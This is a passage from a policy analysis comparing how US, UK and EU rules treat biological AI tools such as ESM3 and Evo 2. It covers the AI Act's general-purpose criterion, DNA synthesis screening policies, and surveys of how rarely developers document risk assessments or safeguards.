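Some of the paper's reasoning is weaker. It argues that because the Commission excludes a model that only generates songs, a model with no human language at all "plainly cannot" qualify. But the Commission excludes the song model because its tasks are narrow, and paragraph 20 explicitly allows for models that do not meet the language criterion. The paper also says that ESM3 receives no human language as input, although it mentions elsewhere that users can prompt the model with keywords. This inconsistency makes little difference to the result, because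 the criterion depends mainly on what a model generates.

Qureshi and colleagues' mistake about the compute of ESM3's downloadable version matters more. They worry most about that version because a malicious user could run it privately, but its compute is far below the guidelines' threshold. If the Commission dropped only the language criterion, the largest ESM3 would meet the test in paragraph 17, but the downloadable version still would not.

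### The Commission's position in 2026

The Commission does not appear to have changed its position. The Digital Omnibus altered many parts of the Act but left the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 unchanged. The Commission's online edition of the Act includes the 2026 amendments and still refers readers to the guidelines on general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to August 2026 and includes none on general-purpose models after July 2025.

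The Commission's publication page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but these dates seem to be errors rather than evidence of a newer version. The criterion it describes is essentially the same, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP and a requirement to generate language, images or audio.

The Commission could still revise the guidelines, which it promised to review when technology or experience made it necessary. It may also use benchmarks to judge generality in future. A suitable benchmark might show whether a protein model has a wide range of abilities, which neither compute nor the presence of language can show.

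### Four proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four ways to bring ESM3 and similar models under regulation:

1. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk.
2. It could revise the guidelines by removing the language criterion, adding an exception to it, or accepting generality within a specialised field.
3. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it was not general-purpose.
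4. The EU could use other laws, such as export controls and new biosecurity legislation.

They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. This makes sense because guidelines alone would impose only the documentation duties in Article 53. Designation would impose a duty to assess risks, starting as soon as the Commission informed the provider.

But designation would require evidence that ESM3 has capabilities or an impact equal to those of the most advanced models. Qureshi and colleagues offer only their subjective judgement of its risks, and the provider could reasonably ask for stronger evidence. The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise, so a model from 2024 becomes harder to designate each year. The power would be more useful for the next large protein model, especially if the Commission used it before anyone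 published the weights.

Amending Article 51 is the only change to the AI Act on their list that could deal with narrow but dangerous tools, but it would also be the slowest. The Parliament and the Council have just amended the Act without making this change, and they may be reluctant to reopen it soon.

The EU's dual-use export rules, in Regulation (EU) 2021/821, control goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. They cover some biotechnology but, according to Qureshi and colleagues, do not list the weights or software of biological models. Adding these could let governments block some transfers abroad, but Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that it would not address misuse within the EU. It would also do little about ESM3, which American developers built and people around the world have already downloaded. Rules on risk assessment could also go in the proposed European Biotech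 Act.

#### The burden on research

The main objection to widening the Act's scope is that it would slow useful biological research. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the research exclusion would protect academic work.

The first part of this reply is convincing when applied to the guidelines. If the Commission accepted generality within biology but kept the 10^23 threshold as its usual test, the change would affect only a few models and would mostly add documentation duties. Companies with the money to train such models could probably also pay for the documentation.

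The second part creates a difficulty because universities produce most publicly documented biological models. If the research exclusion protects academic work, it also leaves much of the field outside the Act, including any academic tool that turns out to be dangerous. Narrowing the exclusion would bring those tools under the Act, but a small laboratory might then have to run state-of-the-art evaluations and protect its model from theft, and could be fined €15 million if it failed. The objection is therefore stronger against amending Article 51 than against revising the guidelines. Legislators who wanted to include narrow tools would have to decide whether a designated model could still qualify for the exclusion in Article 2(6), and who would pay for the assessment if it could not.

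## Screening DNA orders in the US, UK and EU

A protein designed on a computer can make people ill only after someone produces the physical molecule. For most laboratories, that starts with ordering DNA from a company that manufactures it. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before the company makes the DNA. The US, the UK and the EU have all turned to screening to reduce biological risk.

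Screening is attractive partly because it avoids the problems that make biological tools hard to regulate. Officials do not have to decide which models are dangerous, set a limit on training compute, or win the cooperation of hundreds of university groups. Open weights make no difference, because the supplier checks the order rather than the tool. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology. Even well-intentioned scientists need their AI-generated designs made, since, as the Congressional Research Service notes, nobody knows whether such a design has any practical value until someone makes and evaluates it.

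Screening of DNA orders began before the current AI tools existed. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s private organisations developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. In 2024 the White House issued OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under the 2023 executive order on AI, and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology.

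### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA that scientists link to dangerous pathogens or toxins. AI-designed sequences can be harder to recognise, so developers have updated their screening software.

The supplier also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a plausible need for the material. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for both checks.

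Laboratories that develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need genetic material from dangerous pathogens, so a match with a sequence of concern is not evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose a hospital laboratory orders part of a viral gene for a new test, and the software flags the order. The supplier's staff fill it after confirming that the laboratory exists, works on that virus and has the right biosafety approval. If they cannot resolve their doubts, they can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

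The supplier keeps records throughout so that investigators can later find out who received what. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the US health department's guidance recommends that resellers, and scientists who pass on material containing a sequence of concern, also verify the recipient and record the transfer.

Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company receives an order for each sequence. The guidance instead recommends that manufacturers verify buyers and have the machines check each sequence before making it.

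### The 2024 US framework

OSTP released its framework on 29 April 2024. Like the policy on dual-use research that followed about a week later, it relied on federal research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from companies that met the framework's screening requirements. Suppliers could ignore the framework, but they would lose those customers.

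Suppliers themselves stated that they followed the framework. Texas A&M University (2025) told its researchers to look for this statement on a public website or in a document sent to them. Buyers could learn from it that a company claimed to screen its orders, but not how well it did so.

Texas A&M applied the requirements to all its life sciences research, whatever the source of funding, and to research abroad that it supported. A funding condition can therefore affect privately funded projects if a university finds it easier to use one purchasing rule for everything. But each university decides whether to do this, and the condition does not cover companies that take no federal money. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* warns that extra California requirements may apply to federally funded researchers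 who place orders at the state's two public university systems, and to the companies that sell to them.

The framework took effect in late April 2025, according to the Rutgers guidance for researchers. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and also led to the July 2026 research policy. The order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives the Biden White House had used in 2024. The two administrations apparently shared this aim, though they disagreed about much of AI policy.

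OSTP missed the early August 2025 deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, universities had to train staff and choose suppliers under a framework the government had already promised to change.

### The November 2026 policy

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which the White House released on 5 November 2026. It binds recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding, so a university that receives a grant and a partner laboratory that it pays from the grant must both comply. The main change is that the government will check the screening itself. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-compliance training provider, describes how the parts fit together:

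1. NIST sets standards for screening and verifies "screeners", the services that check sequences, against them.
2. Suppliers send the orders covered by the policy to a verified screener. They also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
3. The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers" that meet the requirements.
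4. Federally funded buyers use only suppliers on the list.

NIST has the most technical part of the work. It will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NIST will also red-team both screeners and suppliers to see how well they perform.

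This is close to the system that Bloomfield and colleagues wanted for biological models, in which a government agency sets a standard and tests against it. Such a system is easier to build for screening, because an examiner can give a screener sequences whose status is already known and count the right answers, without making any of them. Nobody has an equivalent set of known answers for what a new protein model might design.

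The policy also tightens the rules for benchtop machines. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but under the new policy a machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The new rules apply only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*, says that Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, worries about the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back.

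The penalties fall mainly on institutions that receive federal money. They can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance relevant to payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so an institution that accepts grant money while misreporting its purchases may face a fraud case as well as a funding dispute. A supplier that fails the standards presumably loses its place on the list and many of its customers.

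Most of this has yet to happen. The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027. 王 reports that Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". That condition is a serious weakness because every later step depends on NIST's standards. If the standards are late, or if NIST can test only a few screeners, the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or rely on weaker evidence that suppliers comply.

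Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects biosafety officers at research institutions to face a heavy workload and finds some of the policy's key terms vague. A future administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress, as this one did with its predecessor's framework.

### Bills to cover every supplier

NTI considers the new system workable but wants Congress to extend it to all suppliers. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and according to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. This helps explain why large American DNA manufacturers support legislation that would regulate them. They already pay for screening, and a universal rule would require their competitors to do the same.

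The campaign became more visible on 3 June 2026 with GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), in which scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The costs of the 
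proposal would fall mostly on an industry other than AI. That does not make it wrong, but the AI executives' support for it is weaker evidence of commitment than support for duties on their own models would be.

Several bills would turn parts of this into law. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat). It would require screening by all providers that sell to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards. House members introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

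NTI wants the sponsors of two bills, H.R. 10197 in the House and S. 3741 in the Senate, to combine them. The combined law would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against both AI-designed and natural sequences. NTI aims to have the law enacted early in the next Congress.

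Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds rare agreement between the political parties and the industry, but also identifies congressional gridlock and regulatory capture as risks. Regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules, is a real possibility because the established suppliers know far more about screening than most legislators and would benefit from standards that resemble their current practices.

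### Voluntary guidance in the UK

The UK relied on voluntary screening guidance, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2024. It covers companies that provide synthetic DNA and RNA, the people who use them, and manufacturers of benchtop machines that make them. The recommended checks on sequences and customers are much like those in the American documents, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty under the guidance.

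The UK guidance is addressed to organisations regardless of how their research is funded, including start-ups with private investors and universities with public grants. It therefore addresses more of the market than the US framework did, but has less power over any part of it. It also has no equivalent of the US purchasing rule, under which suppliers that do not screen lose grant-funded customers.

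Suppliers have no new duty for now, but the government said in July 2026 that it would explore biosecurity legislation, and mandatory screening would be an obvious candidate. The government's 2024 test for AI legislation was that it should reduce risk without unduly holding back innovation. That test is much easier to meet for DNA orders than for biological tools, because many suppliers already screen orders and still serve ordinary researchers.

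American rules may affect British suppliers before British law does. Hopkins argues that US requirements for market access could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, by giving companies an economic incentive to screen. A British company that wanted to sell to American universities would have to meet NIST's standards, and once it had paid for a verified screener, it might screen all its orders. A company with no American customers would not have this incentive.

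### The EU's Biotech Act proposal

The EU had no common binding rule on screening in 2024. The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act*, dated 16 December 2025, describes "divergent or absent national rules". The Commission argues that these raise costs for companies, put some at an unfair disadvantage and weaken prevention. Most of the proposal aims to make European biotechnology more competitive, but one chapter deals with misuse.

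The chapter centres on "biotechnology products of concern", which an annex would list. The Commission gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example. Only people and organisations with a "legitimate need" could obtain or use these products. The restriction would apply to everyone in the EU and to customers abroad, whether publicly or privately funded. The Commission could update the list through delegated acts, which are quicker to adopt than a new law.

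For each sale of a listed product, a supplier would have to:

- verify the customer's identity and record the transaction;
- ask about the customer's institution and the intended use;
- judge whether the need is legitimate, considering such things as the customer's past work and facilities;
- refuse a suspicious order and report it within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police.

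Suppliers would keep these records for three years, compared with at least eight under the US policy. They would not have to repeat the full check on a regular customer within five years if the new order was similar to earlier ones. Scientists who share a listed product would have similar duties, unless the recipient works for the same organisation. Online marketplaces would also have to watch for suspicious orders, and new benchtop machines would need built-in screening for sequences of concern.

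National authorities would enforce the rules and could demand records, inspect premises and make test purchases. Member states could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. For a supplier with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would be €500,000, whereas a company of the same size that provides a general-purpose model could be fined up to €15 million under the AI Act. The lower maximum is more proportionate for small suppliers, but each country would set its own penalties within the limit, so enforcement could bring back the differences between national systems that the Commission wants to remove.

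The EU's proposed screening rules are not in force, and the regulation containing them appears to be still a proposal in December 2026. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, a summary of the proposal, confirms that it is following the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council have an equal say. *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία*, a report from the Cyprus News Agency (ΚΥΠΕ), shows that the Council's agreement in June 2026 was a negotiating position on a separate directive, about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs.

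#### An alert system for biological models

The proposal also addresses biological AI tools, though it would not regulate their developers. It would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity of up to 25 independent experts. The group would monitor the capabilities and risks of AI models in biology throughout their life cycle, help prepare guidance on responsible innovation and advise on the list of products of concern.

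If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model covered by the AI Act posed "biological systemic risk", it would inform the Act's own scientific panel, which could alert the AI Office. If the Act did not cover the model, the group would alert the Commission and the member states, giving the factual basis for its suspicion and a contact for the developer. The Commission and the member states would then have to take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks".

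The second route matters most for biological tools because it would not require a model to be general-purpose or to exceed a training compute threshold. When drafting it, the Commission also accepted that some biological models may fall outside the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Act already deals with the problem.

This power would still be modest. The draft does not define "appropriate measures", and the articles on the advisory group do not require developers to test their models or answer the group's questions. The experts would probably have to rely on published papers, as in the regular reviews that Halstead and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed for Britain. An alert about an open-weight model could come after thousands of people had downloaded it. The article on responding to alerts also refers to the wrong paragraph.

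Another chapter of the proposal would support projects that prepare high-quality biological datasets for training AI models. Epoch AI thinks that data now limits these models more than compute does, so the projects could make the models more capable. That is a reasonable aim for an industrial policy, but it also makes the advisory group more necessary.

### Privately funded buyers

The three systems differ most in how they treat a buyer who takes no public money:

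| | Status in December 2026 | Must suppliers screen orders from privately funded buyers? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | Adopted, with full force in October 2027 | No | Loss of federal funding for the buyer's institution |
| UK guidance | Voluntary | No, but the guidance recommends it | None |
| EU proposal | Not yet law | Yes, for products of concern | Fines of up to 5% of the supplier's worldwide turnover |

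Like US research policy, the US screening policy does not cover privately funded work, so a start-up with private investors can order DNA from a supplier that is not on the government's list. The policy encourages screening of all orders but, as NTI points out, includes no way to achieve this. Many private orders will probably be screened anyway, because a large supplier may find it simpler to treat all its customers alike. Esvelt hopes the policy will have this effect.

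Of the three, only the EU proposal would close the gap by law. It bases the duty to screen on the product and the supplier, so the duty would apply regardless of where a customer's money came from. If Congress passed a bill of the kind NTI wants, the American system would do the same. It would also add government testing of screeners, which the EU proposal does not describe in as much detail.

Full coverage may not be realistic in the near term. Monrad and colleagues aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with 90% correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want synthetic DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. These targets are demanding but would still leave some suppliers outside the system.

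### What screening can stand in for

Screening DNA orders can make up for some of the missing rules on biological tools. Qureshi and colleagues calculate an attack's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so making one step less likely to succeed can offset a tool that makes another more likely to succeed. As an illustration, if a tool doubles an attacker's chance of finding a design that works and screening halves the chance of obtaining the DNA, the overall probability stays the same.

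Screening works only against attackers who depend on commercial suppliers. Esvelt hopes that screening every customer would make it harder for skilled individuals acting alone to get synthetic DNA for malicious use. But well-resourced groups such as state weapons programmes, which Moulange and colleagues expected to misuse biological tools first, can get what they need in other ways. Screening may therefore address the worry that chatbots help more people attempt an attack better than the worry that biological tools help experts carry out a worse one.

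Screening DNA orders is also a poor substitute for a risk assessment. A government that checked every order would still not know what the next protein model could do, and screening would not require the model's developer to find out. The checks come after a tool is public, when it is too late to limit who can use it. Gronvall adds that synthetic DNA is only one part of the problem, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

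Developers could make screening easier for suppliers by watermarking the designs their tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated protein sequences and structures without degrading their function. A supplier could use the watermark to learn about a design's origin, which the sequence alone might not reveal, but only if the developer had chosen to build watermarking into the tool.

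## What developers do when no law requires it

In 2024 no law clearly required the developer of a biological tool to assess its risks or hold it back. The lack of a requirement matters more because most developers publish no sign of doing either voluntarily, though a few prominent ones do.

### Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models

The broadest evidence comes from a survey commissioned by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and published by Epoch AI in February 2026. Searches of three academic databases produced about 34,000 candidate papers. AI screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and recorded details such as each biological model's training data and safeguards. The resulting database covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand, mostly ones from prominent groups, in leading journals or with many citations.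 AI annotated the other 1,124, and people checked every entry that listed a safeguard but no others.

Epoch AI used fairly strict definitions. A risk assessment had to be a formal process before release, such as threat modelling or consulting biosecurity experts. An evaluation had to test whether the model could do something dangerous. A safeguard had to be a concrete measure, such as filtering harmful outputs or removing dangerous sequences from the training data. Merely stating in a paper that the model's benefits outweighed its risks did not count.

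The published results are percentages. This table adds the approximate numbers of models that they imply:

| Documented practice | Share of all models | Number of models | Frontier language models | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Evaluation for dangerous abilities | 2.3% | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 21 | 17 |

The database includes about 22 frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, because they can help with biological research. Of these, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Frontier models also account for most of the risk assessments, so the overall assessment rate of 2.5% overstates how often biological tools are assessed. Without the frontier models, the rate falls to about 1%.

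#### What the survey could miss

The survey counts only what developers wrote down. A laboratory that asked a biosecurity expert for advice but didn't mention it in its paper would count as having done nothing. The survey also reveals little about models that drug companies build for their own use, and it leaves out papers that the researchers would have had to buy individually.

People confirmed the safeguards the AI found, but outside the 72 notable models they did not look for ones it missed, so any remaining errors would tend to make the count too low.

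A person checked all 72 notable models, and about 25 had safeguards. If the 72 include all the frontier language models, about 4 of the other 50 (8%) had safeguards. Well-known biological tools seem more likely to have safeguards than obscure ones, but most still have none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study, which found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

Some developers do much more. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, which collects developers' public statements, has an entry for AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins and other molecules interact. The developers acknowledged that people could misuse it, involved experts in a risk assessment, tested it for dangerous uses and consulted other scientists. They also kept it on a secure server that requires a login. Few university groups have the staff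 or money to do all this.

A more basic limit is that most of the 1,196 models may pose little risk. A model that predicts how well the body absorbs a medicine, for example, may need no biosecurity safeguard. The survey therefore does not show that 97% of developers were careless. Knowing what the developers of the most dangerous tools did would be more useful.

### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tried to identify those tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). A slide presentation by Zakaria (2026), *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method. The team collected 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from a further targeted search. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the total as 1,107. The team narrowed the list to 367 tools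 that might be at the frontier of their fields, and then to 57 for detailed assessment.

The 57 tools came from eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation. The team chose tools that varied in their tasks, their designs and the abilities that someone might misuse. It then gave each tool an overall score that combined a judgement of its potential for misuse with a judgement of how mature and available it was.

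The team rated 13 tools "Red", meaning it recommended action. Another 15 were "Amber" and needed case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. The 13 make up 23% of the tools assessed, but this percentage does not apply to biological tools in general because the team deliberately selected advanced ones. More than 13 of the 1,131 tools may be dangerous, since 310 on the shortlist did not get a detailed assessment.

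Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, which is not very surprising because availability was part of the score. More tellingly, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. If developers were judging the danger and holding back the riskiest tools, those tools should have been harder to obtain. A weak correlation could go undetected in a sample of 57, but there is no sign of a strong one.

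The index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution, because a public ranking could help someone find a dangerous tool. Epoch AI similarly removed the safeguard details from its public database, though researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for them. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the developers of the 13 Red tools assessed the risks before release.

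An index like this also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated successor, which it describes in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Software will search for new tools and sort them for experts to review. RAND will give the public summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments.

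The observatory will also include a calculator for developers, which will estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards based on the model's characteristics and the developer's release plans. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate, but a small laboratory with no biosecurity specialist could choose to use it to help make a first assessment.

### The protein designers' commitments

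Protein-design scientists had already promised to assess their own models. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, which led to a public statement in March 2024. According to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), 154 people had signed by mid-March. The number later passed 170. The signatories include David Baker, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for computational protein design, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

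*Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* counts ten voluntary commitments. Among other things, signatories agreed to:

- avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse;
- review the safety and security of new protein-design models before releasing them;
- publish reports on their research practices;
- raise the alarm about worrying research;
- buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to industry standards.

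They also supported openness, so that other scientists could examine their models. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, they would restrict access only for systems that "present identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

The promise to review models before release is close to the duty that US and UK law lacked, but no outside body checks the reviews or penalises a signatory who skips one. Each signatory decides which risks are "meaningful". The signatories signed for themselves, not for their universities or companies, so those institutions have no obligation to support the promise with money or staff.

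Epoch AI's survey is a rough test of the commitments because it covers models released from about six months after the statement, and protein engineering is one of the two largest categories in its database. More than 170 leaders of research teams had signed, yet the survey found only about a dozen documented risk assessments outside the frontier language models. Some signatories may have released no models in that period. Others may have reviewed theirs without mentioning it, but that would be a weak defence because they had also promised to report on their practices.

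The commitments may still have influenced policy. GeekWire compared the process to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering. The US government later made similar rules a condition of research grants. The promise about DNA suppliers also resembles a government rule, the purchasing rule that the White House announced in April 2024, but the government has not adopted a similar rule for reviewing models.

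The signatories planned to revisit their commitments regularly, and a workshop in January 2025 built on them. Its report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommends actions for scientists, policymakers and research funders. Funders could do the most to make the commitments effective, because they can ask for a risk review before funding a model.

### Data filtering in Evo 2 and ESM3

The developers of two of the best-known biological tools took precautions that no law required. The non-profit Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of the training data for its genome model, Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the open version of ESM3, and kept the larger versions on its own servers.

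Data filtering suits open models, and a developer can do it without running risky tests. EvolutionaryScale's tests on ESM3 suggested that filtering mainly disadvantages scientists who study the excluded viruses for good reasons.

Developers rarely filter training data. Excluding frontier language models, about 17 models in Epoch AI's database have any safeguard, and developers filtered the training data for only about six of these. For the others, they mostly used safety techniques applied after training.

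Filtering may also fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further and recovered a modest ability in an area that the filtering was meant to protect. Epoch AI did not assess how well any safeguard worked, and it warns that having one does not show that a model cannot cause harm. The 3.2% figure counts attempts to reduce misuse, so the share of models with effective protection may be lower.

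Keeping a model on a server is a stronger safeguard because the developer can check users and block requests. Only 3.8% of the models in the database are available solely this way. NTI has published a framework for limiting access while keeping models available to scientists. It recommends matching the level of access to the risk and verifying that users have a legitimate purpose.

Until recently, developers who wanted to be careful had little practical help. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (2025), Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues described the available steps for reducing the risk as underdeveloped, despite a lot of work on measuring it. In August 2026, RAND recommended nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding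 against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### Whether a legal duty would help

The surveys show that voluntary assessment is rare, but not that anyone has been harmed as a result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked. Scientists have designed complete viral genomes with Evo models and tested them successfully, but only for viruses that infect bacteria. This is only mildly reassuring, because experts still dispute the size of the risk, the main worry is a rare but very severe event, and a group planning an attack would not publish its work.

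It is also unclear whether a legal duty would have prevented any harm. The survey cannot show whether the law is the reason 95% of frontier language models have safeguards. Their developers have faced EU duties since August 2025, but leading companies were already publishing safety policies in 2023. These developers are also few, rich and closely watched, so money and public pressure could also have led to the safeguards.

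Universities that build biological tools face much less of that pressure. The survey results are also consistent with Halstead's view that self-regulation is less likely to succeed in a field with so many developers, although they do not prove that the number of developers is the cause.

A law requiring a written risk assessment would almost certainly increase the number of assessments. Its effect on safety would depend on their quality, and good tests are still scarce. But the survey strengthens the case for a reporting requirement. Without one, even the literature reviews proposed in the UK often could not show whether a developer had examined a model and found little risk or had never considered the question. A one-page assessment sent to the government would at least show which developers had looked for risks.

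## Scope and enforcement compared on six tools

On paper the American, British and European systems look very different. For most people who build biological tools they come to much the same thing, which is easiest to see by applying all three to particular models:

- the largest version of ESM3, which took about 10^24 FLOP to train and runs only on the developer's servers;
- the small version of ESM3, which anyone can download and which took at most 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP;
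- xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP;
- Evo 2, a genome model with open weights that the Arc Institute, an American non-profit, released in early 2025;
- an imaginary university model that took 10^20 FLOP and predicts a single property of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads;
- a general language model that took more than 10^25 FLOP and learned mostly from text, with some biological data.

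Evo 2 is probably above the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the 2023 US order and almost certainly below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. It has 40 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI, which makes it one of the largest models built specifically for biology. By the usual formula, training a model of that size takes 10^23 FLOP for about 420 billion tokens and 10^25 FLOP for about 42 trillion. Public databases held about 3.4 billion DNA sequences in early 2024. If each base is one token, sequences averaging only 125 bases would have been enough to pass the US threshold. The largest known biological training runs took only about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

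The university model is hypothetical, but tools of its type exist. Epoch describes pathogen property prediction as a fairly small category that is particularly relevant to biosecurity. In its 2026 database, 38 models were trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Such a model can also be cheap to train, since 10^20 FLOP would cost about $170 at the rate Halstead gives for xTrimoPGLM's hardware.

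The table shows which of four duties each developer had: to report the model to the government, assess its risks, mitigate them or limit its release. It leaves out the criminal law on weapons and the general conditions of research grants.

| Tool | US, end of 2024 | US, December 2026 | UK, both dates | EU, end of 2024 | EU, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest version | Probably report | None | None | None | Probably none |
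| ESM3, small open version | None | None | None | None | Probably none |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | None, because the developers are in China | None | None | None | Probably none |
| Evo 2 | Not yet released | None | None | Not yet released | Probably none |
| University model | None | None | None | None | None |
| General language model | Report, but only above 10^26 FLOP | None under federal law | None | None until August 2025 | Report, assess and mitigate; limit release if necessary |

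"Probably none" reflects the Commission's guidelines, under which a protein or DNA model could count as general-purpose but is unlikely to. If the Commission accepted generality within biology as enough, the obvious candidates would be the largest ESM3 model, xTrimoPGLM and Evo 2, although the Arc Institute could argue that giving Evo 2 away is not a commercial activity.

The table records what developers had to do, which can differ from what they did. The Arc Institute did not have to examine Evo 2 before releasing it, but Epoch lists the model among the few biological models whose developers documented both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

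### The small model that no rule covers

None of the systems covers the university model at either date. Its training compute is a thousandth of the old US threshold for biological models. It does one task and generates no language, so it would not meet the EU's definition of general-purpose even on a broad reading, and an academic group could probably also rely on the research exclusion.

Lowering the compute thresholds would be a poor solution. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP could also cover RoseTTAFold and much of ordinary protein science, while still exempting a slightly smaller model that predicted the same thing. The proposals that could cover the university model do not depend on compute. Bloomfield and colleagues would have required evaluation of any model trained on especially sensitive data, and the expert group in the proposed European Biotech Act could raise an alert about a model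 of any size.

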